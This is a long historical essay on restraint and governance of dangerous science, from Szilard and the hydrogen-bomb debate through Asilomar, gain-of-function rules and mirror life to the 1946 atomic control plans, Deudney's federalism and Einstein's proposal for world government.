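In 1939 Szilard had won over almost every important laboratory, but Joliot's refusal undid the agreement. Joliot was as alarmed by Hitler as Szilard was, but thought that a bomb was many years away. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes the general problem. Suppose several groups can each take a step that would harm everyone, and each tries to judge whether it is safe. The group most likely to act is the one that most underestimates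 the danger. The risk therefore grows with the number of groups, even if all of them are careful and mean well.

If ten laboratories are considering the same harmful experiment, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of misjudging it as safe and going ahead, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. With one laboratory the chance is 10 per cent, and with fifty it is over 99 per cent. Real laboratories read the same papers and share many assumptions, so their mistakes are not fully independent. If all ten always made the same judgement, the risk would fall to 10 per cent.

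Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that each group give weight to the judgement of the others, for instance by voting. If the ten laboratories went ahead only when at least six thought the experiment safe, the chance of harm would drop to about 1 in 7,000. A veto for every laboratory would be safer still, but it would also block more safe and useful experiments. If each laboratory has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking such an experiment dangerous, a rule of unanimity blocks it 65 per cent of the time.

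### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

In 1949 scientists had a formal part in deciding whether to develop a weapon. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee of scientists whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super". J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, chaired the committee. The committee estimated that the project had a better than even chance of success within five years, but all eight members present opposed it (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

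Their main technical point was that a hydrogen bomb's power has no natural upper limit, because engineers can always make the explosion larger by adding more deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen. Six members, including Oppenheimer, concluded that such a bomb "might become a weapon of genocide" and that the United States should never make one. They thought the country could forgo the bomb without leaving itself exposed. In their view, building it would not deter the Soviet Union from building its own, and if the Soviets ever used one, the existing American stock of atomic bombs could do comparable damage in return.

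Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi called the hydrogen bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted to link American restraint to an invitation from the President for other countries to pledge not to develop it. Nobody could perfect a hydrogen bomb without exploding one, and other countries could probably detect the explosion from a distance, so the pledge could work without inspectors. The superpowers later relied on the same kind of detection for the 1963 test ban.

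Supporters of the bomb rejected the charge of genocide. One argument in the State Department's records was that an attacker could warn a city's inhabitants to leave before destroying it. The Commission passed the question to President Truman, who in January 1950 ordered the work to continue. In 1952 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. In 1953 the Soviet Union tested a smaller weapon that drew part of its energy from fusion, and in 1955 it tested a full hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer had changed his mind by then. According to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*, a design breakthrough by Teller in 1951 persuaded him that the bomb was feasible and that the Soviets would eventually make one.

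In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, judged the committee's advice basically correct. He argued that the United States could have waited for a Soviet test and still caught up before the balance of power changed. This suggests that waiting carried little military risk, but not that it would have prevented the Soviet bomb. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design that bomb, wrote in *Memoirs* (1990) that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness. The United States never made the offer that Fermi and Rabi had proposed, and the public could not debate it because the report stayed secret until the 1970s.

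### The pause in genetic engineering

Biologists had more control over their own work. In the early 1970s Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from different sources, and Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer then showed that bacteria would copy such combinations. Colleagues who heard about the work in 1973 wrote to the US National Academies asking for a study of the hazards. In 1974 Berg and others published a letter calling on scientists everywhere to "voluntarily defer" certain experiments until they could hold a conference. Nobody had been harmed, and the experiments that worried them most had not yet been done. Berg later recalled that there were no data showing whether there was a danger.

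As far as anyone knows, every laboratory observed the moratorium. It lasted about seven months, until the Asilomar conference of February 1975 replaced it with the system of containment levels described earlier. American regulators based their rules on the conference's recommendations, and many other countries followed. Regulators relaxed the rules within a few years, as experience suggested that most of the experiments were safe. The moratorium's organizers had an easier task than Szilard, because no world war was approaching in 1974, most of the laboratories depended on public grants, and the pause delayed their work by only months.

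The organisers also kept the subject narrow, leaving gene therapy and biological warfare off the agenda. Sundaram counts about 150 molecular biologists, a handful of lawyers and one bioethicist at Asilomar. The historian Charles Weiner complained that the organisers had treated the issue as "a technical problem to be solved by technical means". During the same years the Soviet Union, despite having joined the Biological Weapons Convention, was setting up Biopreparat, a secret organisation that would use genetic engineering to make weapons.

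### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

In 2011, scientists and officials had to decide how to handle the kind of experiment that Asilomar had postponed. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. They wanted to know whether the virus could start a human pandemic and which mutations to watch for. An American advisory board first asked the journals to leave out key details, then changed its mind, and both papers appeared in 2012. Influenza researchers voluntarily paused such work for about a year. The US government suspended funding for some of it from 2014 to 2017, and afterwards reviewed projects case by case.

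The Trump administration has now gone much further. Its policy of July 20, 2026 (ASPR, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026) bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful in any of seven ways. These include greater transmissibility, resistance to vaccines or drugs, and the recreation of an extinct pathogen (Clemson University, *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). American scientists did the last of these in 2005, when they rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus. In its policy document (2026), the U.S. government justifies the ban on the ground that some research "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance".

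Older American rules relied largely on a list of pathogens. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the new policy is based on an experiment's possible consequences instead. A list is easy to check but leaves out whatever regulators did not foresee. In *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, Tucholski (2026) finds this gap in the rules for artificial cells, which may not match any organism or DNA sequence that regulators have named. A rule based on consequences covers new inventions, but researchers may not know in advance whether it applies to them.

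Critics of the policy have focused on that uncertainty. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long called for stricter oversight, fears that officials could apply the policy too loosely or too strictly, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (roughly, "New US rules on high-risk pathogen research stir controversy among scientists") (2026). The government had already paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is usually treatable. Scientists who break the new rules can lose federal funding and be barred from new life sciences grants for five years, which gives cautious researchers a reason to avoid the whole area.

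An independent board, rather than the funding agencies, will review doubtful proposals. But the board will see a project only if somebody recognises the danger, and the policy makes the lead scientist responsible for continuously assessing the work. A strict top-down rule therefore depends on the research culture that Sundaram wants to improve. The policy also covers only publicly funded research. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that officials will only "explore" rules for privately funded work. The policy was due to take effect in mid-November.

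### The warning about mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses one form of each. Its DNA, for example, is right-handed. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. No such organism exists, and making one would take another 10 to 30 years, according to both *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026).

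In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should try to create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so the antibodies of people and animals, and the equivalent defences of crops, might not work against a mirror bacterium. Antibiotics might fail too, and the viruses and microbes that normally prey on bacteria might not attack it. It could then spread through the environment with little to stop it.

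Two of the signatories, Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, had once hoped to help create mirror life, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. The article adds that American taxpayers put three million dollars into a project to build mirror cells in 2019. It also notes how often the words "may" and "possible" appear in the 300-page technical report behind the warning. Nobody knows how infectious a mirror bacterium would be, and the most direct way to find out would be to make one. The case for stopping rests on the size of the possible harm and on how little anyone would lose without the organism.

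Mirror molecules last longer in the body than ordinary ones and may make good drugs. Experts at a British government meeting in January 2025 therefore urged regulators to distinguish individual mirror molecules from anything that can reproduce itself (meeting notes, Government Office for Science, 2025). Gérard Escher, an adviser at the Geneva foundation GESDA, took a similar view in a later debate, preferring a few narrow red lines to a sweeping global framework (GESDA, *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1*, 2026).

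Research steps that are harmless individually can be dangerous together. Some laboratories are making mirror enzymes, including ones that copy mirror genetic material. Others are learning to assemble an ordinary cell from scratch, and someone could eventually combine the two skills. Ireland reports that the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a group of experts formed to deal with the problem, warned at the end of 2025 that such research might accidentally open the way to mirror life. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, recommends setting international limits well before anyone can build a mirror organism. NTI's *Risky Business* suggests that suppliers of special enzymes and reagents screen their customers, and that funders and publishers enforce the same limits.

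So far governments have mostly held meetings about mirror life. The American policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for it, but according to Huxiu no government has made the research illegal, and scientists disagree about whether to ban it now. Ireland found no group known to be trying to build a mirror organism. The restraint is therefore almost entirely voluntary, and researchers have given up little by it, because nobody could have built a mirror organism yet.

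### Building the defences first

Science governance can also change the order in which technologies arrive. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom named this idea differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. Suppose a method for making deadly viruses would arrive in 2040 and a way to produce vaccines within weeks would arrive in 2045, leaving the world exposed for five years. If funders delayed the virus method by three years and brought the vaccine technology forward by three, the vaccines would be ready a year before the threat, and nobody would have to suppress the dangerous knowledge permanently.

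Governments can do much of this steering without an international agreement. A country that pays for better ventilation, disease monitoring or faster vaccines becomes safer whatever its rivals do, and other countries often benefit too. Slowing dangerous research still requires cooperation. It can also be hard to tell whether a project is protective or dangerous. Fouchier and Kawaoka saw their work as preparation for a pandemic, but critics thought it could cause one.

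### Rediscovery, lost benefits and self-interest

Many scientists doubt that holding back achieves anything, since someone else will make the same discovery. The Paris and New York groups, for example, found the neutrons from uranium within weeks of each other. But a delay can matter a great deal, as the German mistake over carbon showed. Proof that something works also encourages others to try it, which is why the majority on Oppenheimer's committee thought the world would be better off without a demonstration of the hydrogen bomb. Rediscovery is most likely when many groups are close to a result and can reach it with ordinary equipment. The objection is therefore weaker for mirror life, which would take years of specialised work and has no obvious use that mirror molecules cannot serve.

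Restricting research can also lead to deaths. CIDRAP reports that the American Society for Microbiology told the government the 2026 policy would shut down work the country needs to fight outbreaks, and that the society's strategy chief, Allen Segal, argued for spending on safer laboratories and training instead. The policy does exempt essential medical products. Its defenders can also point to Asilomar, where a short pause did not prevent genetic engineering from producing human insulin by 1978. But that comparison supports temporary or narrow restrictions, and the pause on tuberculosis projects was neither short nor well targeted.

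Scientists also have a stake in the decision. Sundaram raises the possibility that the biologists at Asilomar regulated themselves so that nobody else would, and their rules did let most of their work resume. But scientists do not always put their own interests first. The researchers who gave up on building mirror cells had more to lose, and they still argued against their own project. Outsiders need expert help to judge such risks, but they can still make the final decision, as when an independent review board decides instead of the laboratory or its funder.

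Moving the decision to a government leaves the conflict of interest in place when the government wants the weapon. In 1949 the US government was the hydrogen bomb's funder and only customer. It was also the judge of whether to build the bomb, and it could overrule every scientist it had asked.

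## A world authority over a single technology: the atomic energy plans of 1946

A government that wants a weapon can overrule scientists who oppose building it. Supporters of the hybrid proposal therefore wanted a world body to control the technology, while states kept their armies, laws and taxes. They hoped to create the part of a world government most urgently needed for survival and avoid the argument about the rest.

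The idea of putting a single technology under a world authority is older than the atomic bomb. In the 1930s many people feared air raids on cities, and internationalists in Britain and the United States wanted world bodies to take over civil aviation and run an international air force. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay that covers the historian Waqar Zaidi's work on these schemes, reports that the Soviet delegation proposed such a force in 1944, at a conference to plan the United Nations. The delegates settled for a promise that states would lend the Security Council their own troops under special agreements, but no state has ever concluded such an agreement.

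In June 1945 the Franck Report applied similar thinking to uranium. It described rationing the ore and, if countries trusted each other more, letting them produce as much nuclear material as they liked while keeping exact account of every pound of uranium mined. That November Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, proposed a plan in stages. Countries would first share basic science, then admit UN inspectors, and finally the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe several such plans and judge one from March 1946 the most detailed.

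That plan came from five consultants to a State Department committee under Dean Acheson. David Lilienthal, who had chaired a large public electricity agency, the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the group. The others were Oppenheimer and executives from Monsanto, General Electric and the New Jersey telephone company. They disagreed at first and expected to produce only a list of options, but after seven weeks of study, including visits to Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, all five supported the same plan. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

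### Why the consultants rejected inspection alone

The consultants first tried to design an inspection system, but soon found that a reactor built for electricity can also make plutonium, and a plant that enriches uranium for fuel can also enrich it for bombs. If countries may own such plants and promise only not to make bombs with them, an inspector who finds a plant learns very little about whether they are keeping that promise.

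Inspection would take many people. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single enrichment plant of one type used at Oak Ridge. Inspectors would have to check individuals as well as meters and accounts, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. The consultants thought Americans would resent this as much as anyone. They also expected the work to be dreary and to attract the kind of people who had joined the Prohibition squads. People who only inspected would soon fall behind those who built the plants, and would not know how to look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

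The security dilemma would make matters worse, because a government that had signed in good faith might still start a secret programme for fear that a rival would break the agreement. The consultants concluded that inspection could work only if nations stopped competing in the dangerous activities, which meant barring nations from running them.

### The Atomic Development Authority

The consultants proposed changing what counted as a violation. Only the Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, would be allowed to mine uranium, enrich it or make plutonium from it. Any other uranium mine would be illegal, whatever its owner planned to do with the ore, and other countries could treat it as a warning. Inspectors might still miss a hidden mine, but a bomb programme needed a long chain of mines and factories, and the consultants thought no government could hide all of it.

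Control would start with uranium because no other natural material can sustain a chain reaction. The plan also covered thorium, since a country that had diverted some uranium could use it to turn thorium into a nuclear explosive. Geologists knew that uranium was widespread but believed that rich ores formed only under unusual conditions, which limited the area the Authority would have to watch. The Authority would own or lease every useful deposit, and its surveyors could return to any region if new knowledge justified it.

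The consultants wanted to leave as much as possible to countries and companies. They classed an activity as dangerous if it supplied the raw material, produced plutonium or enriched uranium in quantity, or developed weapons. Safe activities included medical work with radioactive tracers, small research reactors and, with some supervision, power stations running on fuel leased from the Authority. But the safe power stations needed fuel that only dangerous plants could make, and those plants, run by the Authority, would generate about as much power as the safe ones. The Authority would therefore have produced about half of the world's atomic electricity.

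Although it was meant to prevent atomic war, the Authority would also have done research on atomic explosives. The consultants wanted it to be the first to know of any new way to make a bomb. They also expected interesting research to attract better staff. An engineer who visited a national laboratory to help with its reactor would probably notice more than a policeman would.

The weakest technical part of the plan was "denaturing", which meant mixing a nuclear explosive with another form of the same element so that it would still fuel a reactor but would not work in a bomb. Barnard and colleagues admitted that a country could reverse the process with a large effort, and estimated that it would need two or three years to make a few weapons from the fuel of one diverted power station. Twelve days after the plan became public, the Department of State's press release *The Acheson-Lilienthal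 Report* (1946) announced that scientists from the bomb project had met to examine how much safety denaturing gave. Denaturing works reasonably well for uranium, which a country must enrich again before using it in a bomb, but nobody has found a reliable way to make plutonium unusable in bombs. Without denaturing, many of the "safe" power stations would have been dangerous, and the Authority would have had to run far more of the industry.

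The plan also had to account for the possibility that a government would seize the Authority's property. The consultants did not think UN guards could stop a great power from doing this on its own territory, so they proposed to spread the plants and stockpiles among countries. Suppose the Authority had similar plants in the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, and the Soviet government seized the ones on its soil. The other three governments would find out at once and could seize theirs. Nobody would have a finished bomb yet, and the Soviet Union would have gained little by moving first. Jonathan Schell's scheme for deterrence without weapons, published nearly forty years later, relies on much the same reasoning.

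The reasoning is sound as long as the countries start level. A government that had secretly designed a bomb and trained crews before the seizure would be ahead, and a country without plants would depend on others for protection. Spreading the plants would also spread the skill to run them. The consultants accepted these risks because they expected several countries to have bombs within five to twenty years if nobody acted.

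The Acheson-Lilienthal Report left the hardest political questions to negotiators. It did not say what would happen to existing American bombs, when the United States would stop making more, or how anyone would punish a violator. It said the Authority should take control of raw materials first and that weapons research could come last. This order favoured the United States, which would still have its plants, its experience and probably its bombs if the scheme collapsed partway through.

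### What Baruch changed and what Gromyko proposed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present an American plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. On 14 June 1946 he presented a revised plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a different plan.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
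|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and plants | The Authority owns the mines and all dangerous plants | The Authority owns or manages dangerous plants; private companies can mine and refine | States keep them |
| First step | The Authority takes control of raw materials | A survey of raw materials, including Soviet ones | A treaty banning atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Given up at a stage to be negotiated | Given up once controls are working | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
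| Punishment | Left open | Swift and certain, possibly including atomic attack | Under each country's own laws |
| Security Council veto | Left open | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |

Baruch thought an agreement was worthless without penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and the Secretary of Commerce, Henry Wallace, all thought the veto mattered little. If a great power broke the treaty, the other signatories could go to war with it whether or not the Council approved, and if they were unwilling to fight, a vote would not help. The veto might have mattered more if the violator were a small country with a powerful protector, because the Council could otherwise have punished it without a world war. But Zaidi and Dafoe are probably right that Baruch spent too much of the negotiation on the veto. After telling the American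 public how important it was to remove it, he could hardly give way.

Gromyko's plan had the opposite weakness, because it called violations a crime against humanity but left each government to punish its own violators. It proposed a UN committee to see that countries kept the agreement, but the United States would have had to destroy its bombs before anyone knew whether the committee could detect a secret Soviet programme. Historians think the Soviet government did not expect the United States to accept, and made the offer partly for propaganda and perhaps also to learn about the American programme.

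The talks made little progress. The United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll that July while the delegates were meeting. In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, arrived in New York sounding conciliatory and then attacked both the plan and Baruch personally at the General Assembly. On 30 December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council.

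In 1947 the Soviet government offered periodic inspection of nationally owned plants. The commission's majority rejected this for much the same reason the consultants had given a year earlier. By then Oppenheimer had lost hope, and he asked Baruch's successor, Frederick Osborn, to withdraw from the negotiations. In 1948 the Soviet Union suggested that the ban and the controls begin at the same time, but the two sides still disagreed about who should own the plants. The commission stopped meeting in July 1949, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb a month later.

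### Why the talks failed

The order of the steps was a real obstacle, not just a pretext. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium and its laboratories while the United States still had bombs. Wallace told Truman that the Soviets held only two cards, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium supplies, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would instead have taken the first large risk.

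A compromise would have been hard to find because any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown American bombers where to strike. Later arms-control treaties avoided this problem by having both sides make similar concessions at the same time. That was possible because each side already had enough weapons to retaliate after an attack, whereas in 1946 only the United States had bombs.

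The American monopoly also made a deal seem less urgent in Washington. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Bush and the chemist James Conant had said in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, which was almost exactly right. Groves based his estimate partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium through an Allied trust, which he claimed in December 1945 controlled 97 per cent of world output. Few people knew the basis for his twenty-year estimate well enough to challenge it.

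The American monopoly on atomic bombs was also less useful than most officials supposed. One war plan of January 1946 called for 196 bombs, but the United States had about seven at the end of that year. Better information might have made American leaders more willing to compromise, though it might also have encouraged those who wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb.

Stalin's determination to have a bomb is the strongest explanation for the failure of the talks. After Hiroshima he committed the Soviet Union fully to building one. He opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil and does not seem to have feared an arms race. The Soviet delegation's scientific adviser expected any international authority to be American in practice, a reasonable suspicion when the United States and its allies dominated the UN. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have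 given up the bomb, but this is a late recollection, and historians have far fewer Soviet records than American ones. Washington also never offered to give up its own bombs early, so nobody can be sure that Stalin would have refused every deal. But his government was spending enormous sums on a bomb throughout the talks.

In 1948, Oppenheimer called Soviet non-cooperation "a most essential part of a true answer" to why the plans had failed, but he thought Americans should still ask why they had failed in something so important to them. He blamed his own government for negotiating in UN forums instead of directly with Soviet leaders, and for praising openness while guarding its secrets (Summerscales, 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*).

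Secrecy and espionage hurt American support for the plan more than they hurt the talks. In a September 1945 poll, about 70 per cent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although about 90 per cent thought the country could not keep it for long. News of a Soviet spy ring broke in February 1946, a month before the consultants finished their report, and support for international control fell sharply. Historians disagree about whether the spying changed American policy towards the Soviet Union, but it probably reduced Stalin's interest in a deal, since spies were already giving his scientists some of the knowledge that the Authority would have shared.

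Any one of these problems alone might have prevented an agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that clearer and better informed policymaking would not have saved the plan. They argue that it could have succeeded only in a very different world, such as one where Stalin had died in 1945 or the two countries had been equal in military power. This seems right, though it is a judgement about events that never happened.

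They draw nine broad lessons for governing other dangerous technologies, and acknowledge that the evidence comes from a single case. One case is enough to show that proposals for world control of a technology are not unthinkable. In 1946 a great power with a monopoly on the most powerful weapon ever made officially proposed to hand the technology to a world body. But support for the plan was clearly shallow, as Truman lost interest within months and Baruch may never have had much. There is also good evidence that secrecy harmed the American government's own judgement, since its war planners did not know how many bombs they had.

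Some of the other lessons are weaker. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest looking for allies among officials who are about to leave office, but this advice rests on guesses about the motives of two men, Secretary of State Byrnes and Secretary of War Henry Stimson. They also recommend giving technical experts a central role. The plan could not have existed without Oppenheimer, but he was also the source of its reliance on denaturing, and scientists had little influence once Baruch took over.

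### Atoms for Peace and the International Atomic Energy Agency

In December 1953 President Eisenhower offered the UN almost the reverse of the 1946 plan. As *Silicon Sovereigns* explains, his "Atoms for Peace" programme would spread nuclear materials and expertise around the world instead of concentrating them in one body. Countries that accepted help would promise to use it peacefully. He also proposed that the nuclear powers contribute uranium from their stockpiles to an international agency, a small remnant of the idea of world ownership.

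The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in 1957, never became an important owner of nuclear material. Governments and companies kept the mines, reactors and enrichment plants, and the agency's inspectors check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. The agency does own a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, roughly enough to fill one large reactor, and can sell it to a country whose normal supply fails for political reasons. By the 1950s prospectors had found far more uranium than anyone expected, so a monopoly of the mines was no longer practical. This undermined both the Atomic Development Authority's design and Groves's hopes of an American monopoly.

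Later events partly bear out the consultants' warning about leaving dangerous plants in national hands. Summerscales names India and Pakistan among the countries that received peaceful nuclear help and later built weapons. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. But the consultants were too pessimistic when they wrote that inspection of national programmes offered no prospect of security. Most countries with nuclear power have never built a bomb. Inspections are only part of the reason, because many of these countries did not want one, but inspections have helped them prove that to their neighbours.

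The IAEA survived because it required much less of governments than the Authority would have done. The United States and the Soviet Union did not have to give up any warheads, so the agency could start work, but it did little to slow their arms race. It has since become the usual model for people who propose a world agency for artificial intelligence.

### Deudney's federal alternative

The political scientist Daniel Deudney has developed the fullest modern theory of a world authority limited to nuclear weapons. *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* (Deudney 2024) starts from the danger that a large nuclear war might make humanity extinct, but Deudney thinks a powerful world state would be dangerous too. *Bounding Power* (Deudney 2007) traces a republican tradition in which security means avoiding both anarchy and its opposite, a hierarchy in which nothing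 restrains the ruler. In ancient times people had to avoid both within a single city. Deudney argues that nuclear weapons have made it necessary to avoid both across the whole planet.

In the interview *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, Deudney (2016) explains why he does not expect a world state. In the past, states usually formed when one group conquered the others or when several joined against an outside enemy. Nuclear weapons make it necessary to leave anarchy among states, but they also make a rival very hard to conquer, though easy to destroy. Humanity as a whole also has no outside enemy to unite against.

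His alternative is for states to bind one another. One way to do this, in his interviewer Luis Cabrera's summary of *Bounding Power*, is for a world agency to hold part of the launch codes for every country's nuclear weapons and release them only under agreed conditions. A president who panicked at a false alarm could not fire alone, and the agency could not start a war because it would have no missiles. The 1946 plan would have put the dangerous plants under one management, whereas this arrangement would divide control of the weapons.

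Deudney's historical model is the United States between 1787 and the Civil War. The states had given up too much independence to count as separate countries, but they kept their own militias, and the federal government had no monopoly on force. He calls this kind of order "negarchy", in which the members mainly restrain one another and nobody commands them all.

Supporters of a conventional world state object that such an agency must either grow into a government or fail. Suppose a nuclear power secretly alters its missiles so that they will fire without the agency's codes. If the agency cannot stop that power, the arrangement fails when the world most needs it. To stop a nuclear power, the agency would need stronger forces than that power has, and would then be a world state under another name. Baruch had the same worry when he insisted on punishment. The American example gives the objection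 some support, since the early Union broke down in civil war and the federal government came out of it much stronger.

Deudney answers that a world government does not have to be a world state, because its authority can come from limits its members place on themselves, without a central army to overpower them. He would combine these limits with smaller nuclear forces that take longer to use. If warheads were few and stored far from their missiles, for example, a country that broke the rules would need time to become a serious threat, and the others could respond before it was ready. He regards existing arms control as an early form of this system, and says the remaining uncertainty is whether it can go far enough and fast enough to prevent a catastrophe.

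This answers half of the objection, because a body that holds launch codes could prevent a hasty or accidental war without becoming a government. That alone would be very valuable. But it would not stop a great power that deliberately left the system and had time to rearm. The other members would then have to threaten war, as Wallace expected the signatories of any atomic treaty to do.

Deudney has also become less hopeful that states will agree to anything of the kind. He used to think the shock of a nuclear attack would persuade them to reform the world order. By 2016 he thought it might instead start another arms race and lead to more attacks.

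## The case for a world government

Deudney's agency could not stop a great power that left the system, so supporters of a world government conclude that states must hand over their armed forces to a common authority. In the 1940s, supporters argued that governments had ended private wars within countries, so a government above countries could end wars between them. More recent supporters point to the possibility that some invention will let almost anyone cause a disaster.

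### Private war and war between states

Emery Reves, a Hungarian-born publisher, made the historical argument in *The Anatomy of Peace* (1945), a bestseller that Einstein recommended. Barons, churches, cities and nations had fought over land, faith, trade and honour, but Reves argued that in every case the two sides had been in contact and had recognised no common authority. "Wars between these social units cease the moment sovereign power is transferred" to a larger unit, he wrote. He expected little from the United Nations because its members had signed a treaty but kept their sovereignty.

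The argument has four steps:

1. Armed groups that recognise no common authority sooner or later fight each other.
2. Within countries, such groups stopped fighting once a government had taken over their armed forces and given them courts to use instead.
3. States are now in the position that those groups were in.
4. States would therefore stop fighting under a common government that had the only armed forces.

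There is good evidence that governments reduce private violence. Manuel Eisner's *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (2003) puts the English homicide rate at about 23 per 100,000 people a year in the late Middle Ages and about 1 in the twentieth century. Laws also had to be enforced. The Holy Roman Empire banned feuds in 1495 and set up a court to hear the disputes, but some nobles went on feuding for decades because nobody could make them stop.

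Governments have had less success with large organised groups. The Taiping Rebellion of 1850 to 1864 killed perhaps 20 million people inside a single empire, and most wars since 1945 have been civil wars. Oppenheimer raised a similar objection to Einstein's plans, because he thought American history up to the Civil War showed how hard it was to build a federal authority over societies with very different values. A supporter could answer that the South could fight partly because the states had their own militias, so a world government should not let its members keep militias.

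Nuclear states would also be harder to disarm by force than barons were. A king with cannon could knock down a rebel's castle and survive, but no army could safely attack a country with hydrogen bombs. A world government could therefore keep the peace as kings did only after the nuclear powers had chosen to give up these weapons.

### Einstein's proposal and the Soviet reply

Einstein told an interviewer in September 1945 that a world government was "the only salvation" for civilisation, according to Teaching Social Studies' *Albert Einstein and the Problem of War*. That autumn he proposed that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain should found one. He wanted Washington to entrust the secret of the bomb to this government rather than to the UN or the Soviet Union, Time's *Einstein on Politics* reported. The general idea had support well outside the peace movement. Henry Stimson,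 Secretary of War when the United States used the bomb, wrote in 1947 that lasting peace depended on finding a way to "the necessary government of the whole", as quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*.

Einstein made his case for world government in an open letter, *To the General Assembly of the United Nations* (1947), republished by The Mahurangi Magazine. He argued that as long as no authority can keep the peace, responsible leaders have to prepare for war, which sustains the security dilemma. He also argued that no government will give more than "lip service" to a treaty on atomic energy while it considers atomic weapons vital to its security. Einstein thought complete agreement on disarmament was impossible until states changed their idea of sovereignty, whereas many diplomats hoped that arms agreements would gradually build trust between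 states.

He regarded the UN as a transitional body and asked for three changes. The General Assembly should have authority over the Security Council, which the veto had paralysed. Voters should elect the Assembly's delegates directly, so that delegates could follow their consciences rather than their governments' orders. And the Assembly should stay in session throughout the transition to deal with crises and lay the foundations of a world government.

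If the Soviet Union still refused to join after sincere efforts to persuade it, Einstein wanted the other countries to start without it, provided they included at least two-thirds of the world's main industrial and economic areas. He thought such a union would be strong enough to give up military secrecy. He wanted it to let Soviet observers attend its meetings and to keep membership open to the Soviet Union on equal terms. He insisted that this partial government must never act as an alliance against the rest of the world, but Moscow would very likely have seen it as one.

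Four leading Soviet scientists replied to Einstein in the Moscow magazine *New Times*, and his Emergency Committee reprinted their letter with his answer. Vavilov, Frumkin and colleagues (1948), in *Doctor Einstein Mistaken Notions and A Reply to the Soviet Scientists*, argued that a world government would be a cover for the worldwide rule of capitalist monopolies. They said the Soviet people had fought off foreign armies to win their independence, and Einstein was now asking them to give it up. They doubted that people in colonies, or in countries under foreign military influence, could vote freely in direct elections, however democratic such elections sounded. They also thought his plan to go ahead without the Soviet Union closely matched what American imperialists wanted.

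Einstein answered that a country insisting on unlimited sovereignty reserves the right to go to war. He asked why people who so disliked anarchy in the economy should defend it between states. He had also argued in the open letter that ideology was not the main cause of the rivalry between the two powers, which would exist even if both were capitalist or both communist.

Scientists in Stalin's Soviet Union could hardly have endorsed Einstein's plan in public, so their letter is weak evidence of what they privately thought. But their objection was reasonable, because a world government built on the General Assembly would probably have started with the same pro-American majority. Einstein expected the Soviet Union to demand guarantees against being in a permanent minority, but he did not explain what those guarantees would be.

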